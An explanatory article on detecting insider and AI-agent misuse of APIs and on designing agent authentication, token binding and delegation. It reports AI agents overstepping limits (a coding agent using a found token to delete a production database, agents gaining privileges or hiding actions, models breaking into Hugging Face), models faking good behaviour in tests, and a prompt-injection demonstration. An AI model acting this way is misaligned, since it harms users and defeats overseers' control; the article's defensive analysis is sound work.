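# Detecting anomalous API usage by insiders and AI agents, and designing authentication and permissions for it

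## Insiders, agents and API calls: the background

Detecting anomalous API usage means finding the few requests that amount to misuse among all those an organisation's own people and programs send to its systems. An application programming interface, or API, is the part of a program that accepts requests from other programs. An API call is a request to read data or perform an action. Most work on a company's computers leads to API calls. For example, an employee who opens a customer's file in her browser triggers several without knowing it.

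Detection is hard because the callers already have authorised access. Security specialists call them insiders, and usually mean employees. In the wider sense, an insider is any caller using access that the organisation granted, whether that caller is the rightful holder misusing it, a holder who has been tricked, or a thief. Official US definitions are also broad. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, notes that the US National Insider Threat Task Force counts harm done "wittingly or unwittingly".

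AI agents now make these calls alongside employees, contractors and ordinary programs. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and APIs. The worked examples all use the same invented organisation, which has 5,000 staff and 2,000 agents and whose systems receive 10 million API calls a day. That is about 116 calls a second, or an average of about 1,400 a day for each person and agent, though one busy agent can make more calls than a whole department.

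### What happens in one API call

Suppose Ines, an account manager at this organisation, opens a customer's record. Her browser sends the customer database a request that specifies an action (read) and an object (customer 4417). The request also carries a token, a time-limited credential that identifies the caller and specifies what the caller may do. A credential is any secret or key that a caller uses to prove its identity, such as a password. Ines received her token that morning, when she logged in with a password and a code from her phone.

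The API first authenticates the call, which means establishing who is making it. It checks that the organisation's login service issued the token, that nobody has altered it, and that it has not expired. If a check fails, a web API conventionally returns error code 401. A successful check proves only that the caller holds Ines's token. If somebody had copied the token from her laptop, the check would still succeed.

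The API next checks authorisation, which is whether the caller may take the requested action. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar or customer records, and the API compares them with the request. A carefully designed API also checks the object, so that Ines can open records only for customers in her own region. If the call fails authorisation, the API conventionally returns error code 403. If it passes, the API returns the record and logs the time, action, object, network address, result and principal. A principal is any identity that can make a call, whether a person, an agent or a service account (an identity that administrators create for a program).

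Later that morning Ines asks an agent to find her overdue accounts and draft reminders. The language model inside the agent only produces text, so the agent's developers have given it a list of functions it may request. The model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names one function and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model turns the tool call into an API call, attaches a credential and sends it. The software then adds the API's response to the model's input, and the model writes the next tool call. Handling forty overdue accounts might take a hundred calls in a couple of minutes, some of them to records Ines would never have thought to open. The API runs the same two checks on every call, without access to Ines's instructions or the model's reasoning.

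| Log field | Ines's call | The agent's call |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 | 09:20:31, with about 100 more in two minutes |
| Principal | Ines | Ines, the agent, or both, depending on the credential |
| Action and object | Read customer 4417 | Read customer 4417 |
| Network address | Her laptop | A server that runs agents |
| Result | Allowed | Allowed |

Most of the problems arise in the row for the principal. The log attributes all of the agent's calls to Ines if the agent uses her token, but doesn't show her at all if it uses its own account. In the strict sense, delegation means that a person or agent lets another agent act for it while both identities stay visible.

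### Five kinds of misuse

Victims seldom publish their logs, so the traces described below are mostly inferences from what the caller did.

The oldest kind is the rogue employee. A New Jersey infrastructure engineer deleted administrator accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare the employer's servers, and was sentenced to 32 months in federal prison, according to Townsend (2026), in *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*. Such an attack would leave a burst of deletions and resets under one administrator's name that looks unlike ordinary maintenance, though the engineer may well have had permission for each action. Slow theft leaves far fewer traces. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor,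 admitted stealing eight software components for breaking into computers over three years. He stole one every four or five months on average, and his senior position gave him good reason to access the material.

A contractor or partner can also share access with people whom the organisation never approved. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a private Discord group had been using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then restricted to about 40 companies because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays that the group gained access on the day of the announcement, that one member worked as a third-party contractor for Anthropic, and that the members guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group used that contractor's credentials, according to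 The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

Anthropic confirmed only part of this. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company acknowledged that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had detected no breach beyond that environment. The details about the group come from Bloomberg's reporting. If they are right, the members asked for simple things such as websites, and did so to avoid notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The requests would then have revealed very little. The more useful evidence would be in the account's activity, with one contractor's login active from several devices or cities, perhaps at the same time, and possibly a run of errors from the guessing.

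An attacker with a stolen credential acts without the rightful holder's involvement. Cameron Wagenius, a US soldier, worked with three alleged accomplices to download data from large customers of Snowflake, a cloud storage service, whose credentials had been exposed and who did not enforce multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a phone code). The wider scheme took call and text records covering more than 100 million AT&T customers, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026) confirms the 70-month sentence. One investigator called the case an insider threat because Wagenius was a serving soldier with a secret clearance, but to the Snowflake customers he was an outsider using insiders' credentials. The likely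 trace of such an attack is a successful login from an unfamiliar network, followed by reads far larger than usual for that account.

Text that an agent reads can misdirect it, because a language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. A sentence planted in a document can therefore work as a command, which is called prompt injection. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this on an agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The company planted instructions in a public problem report. When the user asked the agent to look through the open reports, it read the user's private projects and copied details from them into a publicly visible proposed change. The test used the company's own material, so it shows that the method works but not how often criminals use it. The log would hold a public read, a private read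 and a public write, all within the user's permissions, so only the sequence would be suspicious. To find the cause, an investigator would also need a copy of the text that the agent read.

Some agents exceed their task with no attacker involved. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups in one API call, and that a 30-hour outage followed, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup’s Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), from the security vendor Secure.com, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. Without being asked to fix the problem, it searched for a workaround and found a token in an unrelated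 file. The token had been created for adding and removing web domains, but it was valid for any operation.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that part of the story rests on the chatbot's own explanation of its conduct, and notes that the data was eventually recovered. The cloud provider's log would show a single permitted deletion made with a valid token, possibly the first deletion ever made with that token.

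The problem extends beyond PocketOS. The research organisation METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by gaining extra privileges or hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incident in that title, in which OpenAI's internal models broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, came later. The count of 44 can't be converted into a rate, because nobody has published the number of harmless agent runs.

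### Staff and models as parallel threats

Companies that build advanced AI meet these problems early because they use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and give them access to code, training systems and sometimes security controls. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two ways this practice can lead to harm. An employee or contractor could misuse or steal a model, or a model could take harmful actions on its own initiative.

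Malicious insiders and misbehaving AI agents can cause the same harms: sabotage of research, catastrophic misuse such as a large cyberattack, and unauthorised copying of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Each threat also increases the other. A strong model lets a malicious employee do much more, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility of a person using a well-behaved model for theft.

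For each route Delaney and colleagues ask about means, motive and opportunity, a scheme that they credit to METR. Means are the abilities to cause the harm, including the ability to do it covertly. Motive is the inclination. Opportunity is the chance to act undetected, given the permissions, monitoring and other safeguards in place. Harm needs all three together, so solid evidence against any one of them lowers the risk. A selection of the evidence that they want developers to report looks like this:

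| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting on its own | Tests of skill at research, hacking and concealment | Tests in which the model appears to be unobserved; records of misbehaviour | Its permissions; whether it can extend its own access; how well the monitoring works |
| Employee or contractor | How much the internal model adds to what public models offer | Background checks; security violations | Numbers of people at each level of access; logging; a second approver for sensitive steps |

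Delaney and colleagues expect some of the three kinds of evidence to last longer than others. The argument that a model lacks the means weakens as models become more capable. The argument from opportunity is strongest when testers regularly attack the controls, but it becomes harder to sustain once a model is better than people at programming and security. They therefore expect motive to matter most in the long run, but admit it is difficult to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour during tests.

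Developers and regulators had already grouped the two threats together. Delaney and colleagues cite OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which safeguards should withstand malicious actors inside or outside the company as well as misaligned models, whose goals differ from what people intended. They also cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes theft or sabotage by models among the insider threats that signatories must guard against. The human threat is not under control either. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted experts on behalf of the research organisation RAND. The experts rated spying through people, and exploiting weaknesses in personnel and process, as highly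 feasible for attackers at every level of ability. Some of those leaks, such as careless talk at a conference, involve no API call and will not appear in any log.

Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that of people. This is reasonable as a claim about damage, since deleting a database does the same harm whether a person or a model does it, but it goes too far as a basis for designing controls. The prospect of prison may restrain an engineer and has no obvious counterpart for a model. A thousand copies of one model can also share the same flaw, which is hardly true of a thousand employees. Pistillo and colleagues caution that much of the evidence of misaligned behaviour comes from adversarial experiments, and that such behaviour may not appear in ordinary use.

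The IAPS scheme fits some of the five kinds of misuse better than others. It excludes mistakes that a model makes for lack of ability, and covers outside hackers only when they collude with an insider. The Snowflake thefts fall outside it. The GitHub demonstration arguably does too, because the motive was an outsider's while the means and opportunity came from the agent. PocketOS may or may not fit, depending on whether one reads the deletion as a mistake or as a knowing breach of limits. Opportunity is the factor all five kinds share, and the one an organisation controls directly when it issues credentials and reads its logs.

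### Why detection and access design depend on each other

A detector usually scores each new call against a behavioural baseline, a model of what a principal or its peers normally do. Recall is the share of harmful events that the detector flags, the false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful. The alert budget is the number of alerts that the available staff can investigate in a day. Even a very low false positive rate can use up this budget at 10 million calls.

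Shared credentials make anomalies harder to detect, trace and stop. Suppose forty of an organisation's agents use one service account, and one night the account reads 30,000 customer records. Any of the forty could be responsible. The account's baseline blends forty different jobs, so one agent's unusual activity may not even stand out. Revoking the credential, which means making it useless before it expires, would stop all forty agents at once, so an analyst might put it off until morning. Giving each agent its own credential would remove all of these difficulties without any change to the detector. In the Mythos case, too, if the requests were as ordinary as the press described, there was almost nothing to detect except who was using the account.

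Broad permissions can also hide misuse. The PocketOS token could perform any operation, so the deletion went through as a permitted call. If the token had covered only domain names, the same attempt would have been refused, and the log would have shown a domain token trying to delete a database, which is clearly wrong even without statistical analysis. Least privilege, the practice of granting only the permissions a task needs and only for as long as it needs them, is usually justified by the damage it prevents. It also helps detection, because some misuse that would have looked like normal work shows up as refused calls.

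It can't do this for everything. An infrastructure engineer has to be able to reset passwords, and Ines has to read customer records. Every call within the limits of the job is permitted, so only a comparison with normal behaviour will distinguish four resets from four hundred. The logs used for this comparison also help whoever sets the permissions. If Ines's agent has had the right to delete records for three months and never used it, an administrator can withdraw that right with little disruption. Any later attempt to delete a record will then be refused, and the refusal will be worth an alert.

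## Authenticating people and agents

A valid token proves only that the caller holds it. How well it identifies Ines depends on how hard it is for anyone else to obtain a token in her name or use a stolen copy. The best methods for authenticating people require them to carry a device and be present to unlock it. An agent can't do either, so its identity has to come from the machine that runs it.

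### Passkeys, device-bound sessions and fresh logins

Ines's phone code stops a thief who has only her password, but not one who uses a fake login page. If Ines types her password and code into the fake page, the thief's software forwards them to the real page within seconds, and the login service issues the thief a token. A login method is phishing-resistant if it fails on a fake page even when the user notices nothing wrong.

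Passkeys have this property. When Ines registers one, her phone or laptop creates a linked pair of keys. The login service stores the public key, and the private key stays with Ines. At each login the service sends a random number, Ines unlocks her device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The service can check the signature with the public key but cannot produce one itself. The signed data also includes the site's domain name, and the browser offers a passkey only to the domain that registered it, so a fake site gets nothing the thief could forward.

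The usual reference for login strength is the *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4 (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define three levels of assurance:

| Level | Proof at login | Phishing resistance | Longest session before a new login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One factor is enough | Optional | 30 days |
| 2 | Two different factors | The service must offer it | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle |
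| 3 | Two factors, including a private key that cannot leave its device | Mandatory | 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle |

Some of these time limits are requirements and others are recommendations. Codes that a user types in never count as phishing-resistant. A passkey that syncs through a cloud account can meet level 2 but not level 3, because its private key leaves the device. Level 2 with a passkey would suit Ines. An engineer who can reset everyone's passwords should use a hardware key at level 3.

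After any login, however strong, the browser holds a token or a cookie (a small file that marks the session as logged in). Malware that copies the cookie from Ines's laptop lets an attacker skip the login. A service can counter this by tying the session to the device. In Google's scheme, Device Bound Session Credentials, the browser creates a private key, stored in the laptop's security chip if it has one, and the service issues cookies that last only a few minutes. The browser must sign with that key to renew a cookie, so a copy on another machine soon stops working. Malware that remains on the laptop can still act through the browser.

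Some actions justify asking users to authenticate again. Suppose Ines tries to export every customer record in her region. An extension to OAuth, the standard most web services use to issue tokens, lets the API refuse the call and reply that her login is too old. Her browser then asks for her passkey, obtains a new token and repeats the request. This stops a thief who has taken over a live session. It also stops an agent working in her browser from exporting the records unnoticed, because using the passkey requires her fingerprint.

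Such requests stop working if people get too many of them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post about agent identity, notes that attackers have flooded people with login prompts until they approved one, and warns that an agent that keeps asking for permission teaches its user to click "allow" by reflex. Fresh authentication therefore suits an export that Ines runs twice a month, but it would be useless if required for every customer record. It also does not stop a dishonest employee who uses his own account. Peter Williams, who stole software components from his employer for three years, could have passed every one of these checks.

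### How a platform identifies a running agent

Two factors are stronger than one because a thief has to steal from two places, such as a password from a person's memory and a phone from her pocket. A program keeps its secrets on one machine. If an administrator gives an agent a password and the secret that generates phone codes, anyone who copies the agent's files gets both, so the second factor adds little more protection than a longer password would. Encrypting the files doesn't solve this, because the agent then needs another secret to decrypt them.

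The platform that runs the agent offers a way out. A cloud provider knows which machine it has started, and the machine's operating system knows which program is running. Together they can vouch for the program without giving it a secret in advance. Engineers call a running program a workload, and the resulting credential a workload identity. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. For the agent that drafts Ines's reminders, SPIRE works like this:

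1. An administrator registers a rule. Any program that runs from a particular software package, under a particular account, on the finance department's servers, gets the name "finance/reminder-agent".
2. When a server starts, a SPIRE helper program on it proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example by presenting a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The reminder agent starts and asks the helper for an identity, over a channel that exists only inside that machine. It presents no password or key.
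4. The helper asks the operating system which program is making the request, looks up its package and account, and compares them with the rule.
5. If they match, the helper creates a pair of keys and the central server signs a certificate that links the public key to the agent's name. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper replaces it about halfway through.

The agent can then present the certificate directly to an API or exchange it for a scoped token. No administrator has to paste a secret into a file. The PocketOS agent found its powerful token in an unrelated file, and a program that gets its identity this way doesn't need to store a token there.

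The certificate proves that the registered program is running on an approved machine, but not what the program will do next. The agent in the GitHub demonstration would still have qualified for a certificate after reading the planted instructions, because its software had not changed. An attacker who controls a machine's operating system can obtain the identity of every program on it, because the helper relies on what the operating system reports.

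Agents on employees' laptops are harder to identify. An agent that Ines installs usually runs under her user account, so the operating system treats it much like her spreadsheet program. NIST warns that such an agent has broad access and can impersonate its user, and that local installation makes it hard to keep a central register of agents. The post suggests running local agents inside a tightly controlled container, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. A container also gives the platform something distinct to identify.

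Many outside services still accept only a static API key, which works until somebody cancels it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends putting a proxy between the agent and such a service. The proxy verifies the agent's identity and adds the key to the outgoing request, so the agent never holds the key and can't leak it.

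Thakker also describes three ways this can fail. If the proxy adds the key to any request, it will also add it to requests from an agent that an attacker has hijacked. If all agents share one key, they look identical in the logs. Putting the vault on the agent's own machine only moves the secret and doesn't protect it. He recommends giving each agent a separate identity and minimal permissions, and keeping a list of allowed destinations. This is one practitioner's advice, but each failure follows from how a proxy works.

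### What a thief can do with a stolen token

A well-authenticated agent still has to send a token with its calls, and most tokens are bearer tokens, which an API accepts from anyone who presents them. NIST notes that organisations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, text documents and logs.

Suppose the reminder agent writes its token into an error log at 09:20, and a contractor reads the log at 09:30. If it is a bearer token, he can use it from his own laptop to read every customer record it covers until the token expires at 10:20, and the database will log the agent as the caller. He could not use a bound token, because it contains a fingerprint of a public key and the API accepts it only from a caller who can prove possession of the matching private key.

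Mutual TLS is one way to provide that proof. TLS encrypts ordinary secure web connections, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and proves while the connection is being set up that it holds the private key. The login service has already written a fingerprint of the caller's certificate into the token, and the API compares that fingerprint with the certificate the caller presents. The caller can use a SPIFFE certificate for this. Mutual TLS can be difficult in practice because the encrypted connection often ends at a machine in front of the API, such as one that spreads traffic across servers. That machine must then pass on the certificate's details, and the API must be able to trust them.

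DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, avoids this difficulty by putting the proof in the request itself. With each call, the agent sends a statement signed with its private key. The statement contains the type of request, the API's address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The API verifies the signature, checks that the key matches the fingerprint in the token, and rejects statements that are too old. It can also reject a statement if it has already seen the unique number. The signature does not cover the body of the request, so the API can't use DPoP to detect whether somebody altered the body in transit.

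| What the thief obtains | With a bearer token | With a bound token |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | Full use from anywhere until it expires | No use |
| A recording of one complete request | Full use from anywhere until it expires | No use under mutual TLS; under DPoP, perhaps a repeat of the same type of call within a short time |
| The token and the private key | Full use from anywhere until it expires | Full use from anywhere until it expires |
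| Control of the agent's machine | Full use, there or elsewhere | Calls through that machine; use elsewhere only if the thief can copy the key |

Binding therefore helps only if the key is stored separately from the token. An agent that keeps both in one configuration file gains almost nothing from binding. A refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new tokens when old ones expire, causes a similar problem if it is stored beside a short-lived token. Thakker calls it "a long-lived secret by another name". A thief who briefly controls the machine may also be able to sign DPoP statements for later use, unless the API requires each statement to include a random number that the API has just issued.

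DPoP needs little computing power. If every API call at the illustrative organisation used it, the APIs would verify about 116 signatures a second on average, and a single processor core can verify thousands. The work is in changing every program that calls an API and every API that receives the calls. NIST judges that DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft from succeeding, for both people and programs. NIST (2026) announced on 15 September that it had finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

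### Four ways to give an agent an identity

An organisation deploying its first agents will often choose whichever credential is quickest to set up. There are four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Attribution | Damage if stolen | Revocation | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's login | The agent's calls look like the owner's | Everything the owner can reach | Locks out the owner too | Almost none |
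| A shared service account | The log identifies the group but not the agent | Everything that any agent in the group needs | Stops the whole group | Low |
| The agent's own lasting key | The log identifies the agent but not the run | One agent's access, possibly for months | Stops one agent until somebody installs a new key | Grows with the number of agents |
| A fresh identity for each run | The log identifies the agent and the run | One run's access, for minutes or hours | Stops one run | An issuing service that must not fail |

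Letting an agent use its owner's login takes no setup, and automatically limits the agent to the owner's permissions. NIST reports that giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common. But because the log doesn't distinguish Ines from her agent, she could steal a customer's file herself and blame the agent. Thakker rules out sharing logins this way and would give every agent its own identity, whether it works for the business, such as by sorting support tickets, or for one person. When an agent works for one person, each request would also carry that person's identity, which is part of recording delegation.

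A shared service account at least separates agents from people, but it must have every permission that any of its agents needs. If one of forty agents must delete records, anyone who steals the credential from any of them can delete records.

Giving each agent its own long-lived key solves the attribution problem and works with services that don't support newer methods, but the keys take work to maintain. If the organisation replaced the keys of its 2,000 agents every 90 days, its staff would have to replace about 22 a day and also cancel the keys of retired agents. This would be manageable for a trial with five agents, particularly with bound keys.

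Giving each run a fresh identity means issuing many more identities, but the process is almost entirely automated. If each of the 2,000 agents ran 20 times a day, the organisation would issue 40,000 identities a day, or about one every two seconds. The main drawback is dependence on the issuing service. If it fails, agents can't start, and an attacker who takes it over can impersonate any of them.

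A behavioural baseline also needs weeks of calls under one name, so a detector would have almost nothing to compare if each identity lasted four minutes and shared nothing with the previous one. The name should therefore have a stable part for the agent and a part that changes with each run, such as "finance/reminder-agent" followed by a run number. SPIRE doesn't add the run number automatically, because it gives the same name to every run that matches the same rule. The organisation can register each run as it starts or, probably more easily, have its login service write the run number into the token.

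A fresh identity per run is the best of the four options on everything except running cost. NIST comes close to recommending it, observing that many organisations run short-lived agents without realising that their credentials and permissions should be equally short-lived.

### Model, software, run or owner

A name such as "finance/reminder-agent" doesn't specify whether it refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The standards are also vague on this point. In November 2026, two working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, discussed the identifiers that OAuth gives to programs. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that people have not always distinguished the software from a running copy. The distinction starts to matter when an agent creates a subagent to do part of its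 task, because both may run the same software.

The language model is the weakest candidate. Hundreds of the organisation's 2,000 agents may use the same model, and so may thousands of other companies, so its name does very little to identify who made a call. An API also can't easily verify which model produced a request, because it receives the request from the software around the model. The model's version is still worth recording, because if one version turns out to delete files without permission, an administrator will want a list of every agent that uses it.

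Deployed software, meaning a particular program with its instructions and tools, is a better basis for permissions. The reminder agent needs the same access every day, and its past calls form a usable baseline. But when fifty copies run at once, an investigator can't tell from the software's name which copy read the wrong file.

They can learn this from the run, and an administrator can stop that run without affecting the other forty-nine. Spruce Systems (2026) proposes something similar in its comments on NIST's plans. Each agent would have a unique identifier, and the platform would attach identity to the environment where the agent runs, alongside its storage and network access. If the platform creates a new environment for every run, each run gets its own identity. The company sells identity products, but its proposal matches how SPIRE already works.

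The owner is the person who must answer for the agent. Administrators need the owner's name so that when Ines leaves the company, they can find her agents and stop them. Ownership is not always simple, though, because one agent may act for several principals within a single task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out.

Flanagan adds a privacy objection. An agent's requests can reveal more about a person than a browsing history does, because they may include the person's aims and constraints. She gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If every service received an identifier that could be traced to that person, the services could combine their information about them. Flanagan also argues that a service can often verify that an agent has authority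 to act without identifying who granted it.

She is mainly concerned with people using agents across the public internet. Inside a company, the need to investigate is stronger, and employees already work under their own names. An organisation can largely address her concern and still be able to investigate if it keeps the owner's name in its internal log and gives outside services a code that only the organisation can trace to the owner.

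The most workable choice is to treat each run of a deployed program as a separate principal and record its owner and model version. Administrators can then set permissions and baselines by program name and still revoke access for a single run.

### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST took up these questions in February 2026 through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would show how to tell agents from people, control what agents may do, link them to the users they act for, log their actions, and track the prompts and data that influenced them.

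The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Booth and colleagues also plan to apply SP 800-63-4, which NIST wrote with people in mind. They restrict the first stage to agents inside organisations, such as office assistants, security tools and programs that write and deploy software. They would leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

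Booth and colleagues mostly raise questions about authentication: what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether its identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, whether to tie that identity to particular hardware or software, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. They describe SPIFFE and SPIRE as one possible method but don't recommend them.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the NCCoE received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. The NCCoE later published a summary. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, described the feedback at an industry conference. More people favoured adapting existing standards than designing new ones. Respondents suggested a range of protocols, including SPIFFE and SPIRE, for identifying workloads and tracing delegated actions.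 NIST has decided to cover consumers' agents as well as those inside organisations.

The August blog post also draws on the responses. It criticises overly broad permissions and too much reliance on human approval, as well as shared logins, long-lived keys and agents on local user accounts. NIST's report AI 800-5 summarises the answers to a separate request about the security of agents in general. Those respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting, which leaves most of the design questions open.

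*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles to guide the project. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. These principles count against borrowed logins and shared accounts, and favour short-lived credentials over lasting keys. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

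The project has not yet produced a working example. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme for a conference session on 10 November, still described the demonstration as "planned". In mid-November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback accepted on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The final product will be a practice guide with example architectures and details of how the NCCoE's laboratories built them. Organisations can already build on OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP, but until the guide appears they have to decide for themselves how to combine them.

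## Recording who acted for whom

Suppose one of the organisation's customers finds that a competitor has his payment history. The security team searches the customer database's log and finds a read of his record under Ines's name at 09:20:31 on Tuesday. Ines remembers opening one record that morning, and it wasn't his. Her reminder agent made about 100 calls in two minutes around then using her token, so the database logged them all under her name. The team can't tell from this log whether Ines or the agent read the record. If it was the agent, they can't tell which run made the call or what led it to that customer.

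An agent that borrows Ines's token also distorts her behavioural baseline. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent with a person's credential inherits all of that person's access but doesn't use it as a person would. Ines opens a record and decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can sweep through every record she is allowed to see. After a few weeks, bursts of a hundred reads would be normal for her account, and a thief with her token could read a hundred records without standing out.

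Security engineers call this arrangement impersonation. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) distinguishes it from delegation. When an agent impersonates Ines, it receives some or all of her rights, and the API can't tell the two apart, even if those rights cover only one scope for one minute. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and its token names both Ines and the agent.

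### Exchanging two tokens for one

The standard describes how a program can trade the tokens it holds for a new one. For the reminder agent, an exchange with delegation works like this:

1. The software around the agent holds two tokens. The subject token identifies Ines, who gave the agent its task. The actor token identifies the agent, which obtained it with its workload certificate.
2. The software sends both to the login service. It also names the API it wants to call and the scopes it wants.
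3. The login service authenticates the software, validates both tokens and applies the organisation's policy. Ines's token may contain a field called "may_act", which names a party allowed to act for her.
4. The login service returns a new token and normally states how long it will last. If the scopes differ from those requested, it must list them.
5. The agent calls the customer database with the new token, and the database can log both names.

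A system can easily end up using impersonation by accident. The actor token is optional, and if the software sends only Ines's token, the new token can't express delegation. Even when the software sends both, the login service may be configured to issue a token that names only Ines. An administrator should decode a few of the issued tokens to check that they also name the actor.

Ines's own token should work only at the login service, as the subject token does in one of the standard's examples. Otherwise the agent could skip the exchange and call the database as Ines. The login service should also authenticate whoever requests an exchange, or anyone who stole her token could exchange it for tokens that work at other services.

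An exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If an administrator cancels Ines's token at 09:21, any tokens the agent already obtained with it stay valid until they expire, unless the organisation has built a way to cancel them too. One example in the standard uses a token that lasts 60 seconds, and a token like that would expire within a minute of the cancellation.

Now suppose the reminder agent asks a second agent, which specialises in invoices, for the amounts owed. The invoice agent exchanges the token it receives, together with its own, for one that the invoice database will accept. The contents of the result might be:

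```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com",
  "exp": 1794907260,
  "sub": "ines",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance/invoice-agent/run-73",
    "act": {
      "sub": "finance/reminder-agent/run-512"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the API the token is meant for (its audience) and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The top-level "sub", for subject, identifies the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, the invoice agent, and the inner one identifies the agent that called it. A longer chain would add more layers, with the earliest actor innermost.

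The standard allows the invoice database to use only the top-level fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the call. Earlier actors are "informational only", so if administrators want to keep the reminder agent away from invoices altogether, the login service has to refuse the exchange. A detector can still use the earlier actors' names, and could raise an alert when an agent that has never needed invoices appears in the chain.

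Inner names are also weaker evidence. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal to make these fields consistent, McGuinness (2026) warns that an issuer may copy them from an earlier token without authenticating those actors itself. This may not matter much inside one company, where the same login service issued every token in the chain, but it matters more when a chain crosses between companies.

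McGuinness also explains why the client identifier, which names the program registered with OAuth, can't identify the actor. One registered program may run many agents. A request may also pass through intermediate services, or into another company where the registration has no meaning. The proposal therefore keeps three identities separate: the registered program, the person whose authority is in use, and the actor using it. It requires each actor's name to come with the naming system it belongs to, so that agents called "invoice-agent" at two companies can't be confused. It also recommends a label for the kind of actor, such as a service or an AI agent.

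### Narrowing permissions at each hop

Naming every agent in the chain does not limit what any of them can do. Each agent should receive no more than its caller had, and no more than administrators allow that agent in general. If P₀ is the set of Ines's permissions and Cₖ is the maximum for the k-th agent, then the permissions Pₖ of that agent should satisfy

Pₖ ⊆ Pₖ₋₁ ∩ Cₖ

Ines may read and edit customer records, read invoices and send email. Her reminder agent might be allowed to read customer records and invoices and to draft email, and the invoice agent only to read invoices. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this narrowing of permissions as a property of any well-formed system. Token exchange makes the narrowing possible but doesn't enforce it, so the login service needs a policy that refuses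 requests for wider permissions.

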